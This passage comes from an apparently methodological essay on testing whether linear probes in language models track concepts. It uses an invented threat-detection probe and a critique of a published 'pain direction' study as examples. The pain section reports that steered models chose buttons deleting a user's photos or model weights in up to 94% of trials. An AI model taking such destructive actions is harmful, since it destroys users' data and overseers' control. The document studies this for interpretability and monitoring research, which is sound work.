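The researcher then tests the probe on four regimes that were not in its training data and, as Yoo and Skapars did, trains a new probe on each one for comparison.

| Regime | AUROC, email probe | AUROC, new probe | Index, email baseline | Index, new-probe baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text messages | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| English film dialogue | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
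| Spanish emails | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Korean text messages | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The average transfer index is (0.72 − 0.5) / (0.94 − 0.5) = 0.5, but the index varies widely between regimes. The probe transfers well to English text messages and hardly at all to Korean ones. Its modest AUROC on film dialogue is mostly due to difficult material, since a new probe does little better there. In Korean, the activations contain the information, but the email direction doesn't pick it up.

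Many studies of psychological directions test them only on new items of the same kind used to build them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, builds directions for traits such as "evil" and "humorous" from 20 questions and evaluates them on 20 others in the same prompt format. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests a much larger change by moving emotion directions between models. Directions taken from one model had essentially no selective effect in another until the researchers learned a mapping between the two models' activations. Anyone claiming that several models share a concept would need such a mapping before comparing the models' directions.

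### Warnings, borderline cases and swapped roles

The near misses are warnings that someone else will do the harm, such as "Those boys are going to break your windows tonight". On the probe's scale, threats average 2.0 and ordinary emails average −2.0. Warnings average 1.1, which is 78% of the way from ordinary emails to threats. The AUROC for threats against warnings is only 0.64.

For the graded series, volunteers rate how threatening they find borderline messages such as "I know where you park". One volunteer's ratings correlate at 0.60 with the others' average, while the probe's scores correlate at 0.35. The direction is therefore a poor measure of how threatening a borderline message is.

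The relational test swaps who harms whom, so that "I'm going to break your windows" becomes "You're going to break my windows". A probe could pass by reacting to messages that begin with "I", so half of the pairs use names instead. In one version, Tom sends Ann the message "Tom is going to break Ann's windows", and in the other, Ann sends Tom the same message. The probe ranks the threat higher in 106 of 200 pairs, or 53%, which is about what guessing would produce.

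Finally, the researcher asks the model whether the writer is threatening the reader. It answers "yes" for 88% of threats and 10% of ordinary emails, a difference of 78 points. Removing the direction reduces the difference to 58 points, while removing a random direction reduces it only to 77. When the researcher instead asks whether anyone is about to come to harm, removing the direction reduces the difference much more, from 84 points to 30.

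The researcher could also steer the model and score the results using the method from *Don't Ask* (2026). This method generates one response with a direction added and another with it subtracted, then has a different model judge which is which. In that paper, the judge's accuracy, averaged over three steering strengths, ranged from 63 to 97% across models and concepts. Accuracy rose with steering strength in 30 of 32 cases. For the threat direction, the judge should also have to distinguish threats from warnings, because steering towards either would make the text more alarming.

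The failure on swapped roles shows that the direction does not track threats, and the results for warnings support the same conclusion. At most, the scores support the claim that, in English, this direction tracks whether someone is about to come to harm, with some influence from violent words, and that the model partly relies on it to answer questions about impending harm. The researcher arrived at this description after seeing the results, so it needs fresh tests with its own near misses, such as "Someone broke your windows last night", which describes harm that has already happened.

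### A published direction for pain

Readers can use the same steps to check published work. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) report a direction for pain in 25 open-weight language models. They define pain to include grief and humiliation, but distinguish it from fear, anger and sadness. They also require the model to represent the pain as its own and as happening now.

They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described kinds of pain, and the other five were controls, such as fear and painless bodily sensations. One version of the dataset used natural wording, and the other used a fixed template in which only one or two key words changed. They took the difference of means between pain and the controls, then removed from it the directions along which the controls varied most.

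| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Claim and rivals | A definition of pain, with separate datasets for rivals such as fear, sadness and numbness |
| New sentences | AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 with natural wording and 0.85 to 0.94 with the template |
| Random labels and untrained networks | Neither is among the validation tests that the paper lists |
| Crossed cues | Injuries without pain scored −0.4 to 0.3, and pain scored about 0.7 to 0.9 |
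| Regimes | Sentences about other people's pain (AUROC 0.91 to 0.98) and 420 conversations; the sentence datasets do not vary the language |
| Graded series | None of the sentence datasets grades pain from mild to severe |
| Roles | The direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering |
| Intervention | With the direction added, some models chose harmful options in 51 to 94% of trials, up from 0 to 5% |

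*World Properties without World Models* (2026) supplies a missing baseline by averaging the static word vectors in each sentence, which give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs. A direction in these averages separated held-out pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 for natural wording and 0.77 to 0.80 for the template. The language models' median for natural wording was 0.98, so word associations alone accounted for about three-quarters of their improvement over chance. But the word vectors only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences with natural wording, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, and did not separate them with the template. The language models' directions separated the two in every model, so they must reflect more than word associations.

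The injury test is the most informative of the original tests. Its sentences describe someone who is injured but feels nothing, so they separate pain from injury, much as adding "not" separates a sentence's truth from whether its words belong together. In every model, these sentences scored below sentences about pain but above all the other controls. Tagliabue and colleagues call injury a minor confound and suggest that the models had not fully processed the statement that nothing hurt by the final token. The scores moved closer to the other controls when the researchers averaged the activations over the whole sentence, which supports this explanation. The explanation is reasonable, but the direction as they used it still partly tracks injury.

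The comparison of harm to the model with suffering in the user comes close to a relational test. The fear and negative-emotion directions showed the opposite pattern, so the result is not just a general response to unpleasant conversations. However, who suffers is not the only difference between a conversation in which a user attacks the model and one in which a user describes their own grief. A stricter test would keep the same insult or injury and change only its target.

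In the intervention, the researchers added the direction to Qwen 2.5 models and gave them buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights. Random directions and a fear direction of the same length produced far fewer harmful choices. But the models also pressed harmful buttons that offered no relief, which one would not expect of an animal trying to escape pain. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction seems to disrupt harm avoidance more than it prompts attempts to escape. In the three functional experiments they list, they read or add the direction but never remove it, so the experiments do not show that a model relies on it when reading or writing about pain.

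The evidence therefore supports the claim that, in all 25 models, the direction separates sentences describing felt pain from several close alternatives. It gives weaker support to the claim that the direction tracks pain as the model's own, and the steering results do not show that the direction works as pain does in animals. The evidence only suggests that the direction extends to other languages. It makes models more likely to produce the Dutch, French and German words for pain, but a proper test would score sentences in those languages.

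### Matching the standard to the claim

A developer might object that a monitor only needs to work, whatever its direction tracks. This is a fair objection to applying every test to every probe, because weaker claims need fewer tests:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The label is decodable | New items and the controls in step 2 |
| The monitor works in a particular setting | Error rates on material from that setting, including its common near misses |
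| The direction tracks the concept | Steps 1 to 6, in every regime that the claim covers |
| The model uses the direction | An intervention, on a task that requires the concept |
| The model treats the members as one class | A new response that spreads from some members to the rest |

Rane and colleagues describe how animal researchers call behaviour "functional" when it meets the outward criteria for an ability but its mechanism is unknown. Adult meerkats give pups injured prey to practise on, for example, and researchers can call this "functional teaching" without claiming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. A developer could likewise call a probe a threat monitor without claiming that the model has a threat direction.

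But whether a monitor works depends on what it is for. Suppose a company runs the invented threat probe on 100,000 emails, including 100 threats and 1,000 warnings. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary emails, the probe flags 45 threats, 260 warnings and 989 ordinary emails. The warnings are also worth reading if the company wants to protect people in danger. But if it wants to suspend people who make threats, the probe will flag almost six people who were trying to help for every threat it detects. A developer building a monitor for suspensions therefore needs the near-miss test, even if they have no interest in concepts. The probe's performance in other regimes also matters if the company expands to Korea or senders learn to reword their threats.

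Another objection is that full transfer is too strict a requirement. Material in a new regime may be harder, as with the film dialogue, and people may apply the label differently there. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (2026) reports such problems in classifiers trained to recognise emotions in text. When the kind of text changed, two types of classifier scored a median of 53% and 57% of what a classifier trained on the new material scored. Between English and German, one of them scored less than half. Collections also differed in what counted as "surprise" or "no emotion", so even a classifier that had perfectly learned one collection's definition would lose points on another.

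These figures are a good reason to use a new probe's score as the baseline and to check that the labels mean the same thing in both regimes, but not to accept an index of 0.5 as evidence of a concept. In the same study, a classifier that ignored word order kept 51% of the score across kinds of English text, so partial transfer can come from shared vocabulary. The new-probe baseline may also be too high, because a new probe may rely on cues found only in its regime. If the original probe falls slightly short of the baseline, the researcher should run the crossed-cue test on both probes before attributing the gap to the original direction.

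The probe's failure in Korean doesn't matter if the claim is only about English emails, but a researcher who claims to have found the model's general direction for threats needs an index near 1 in Korean too.
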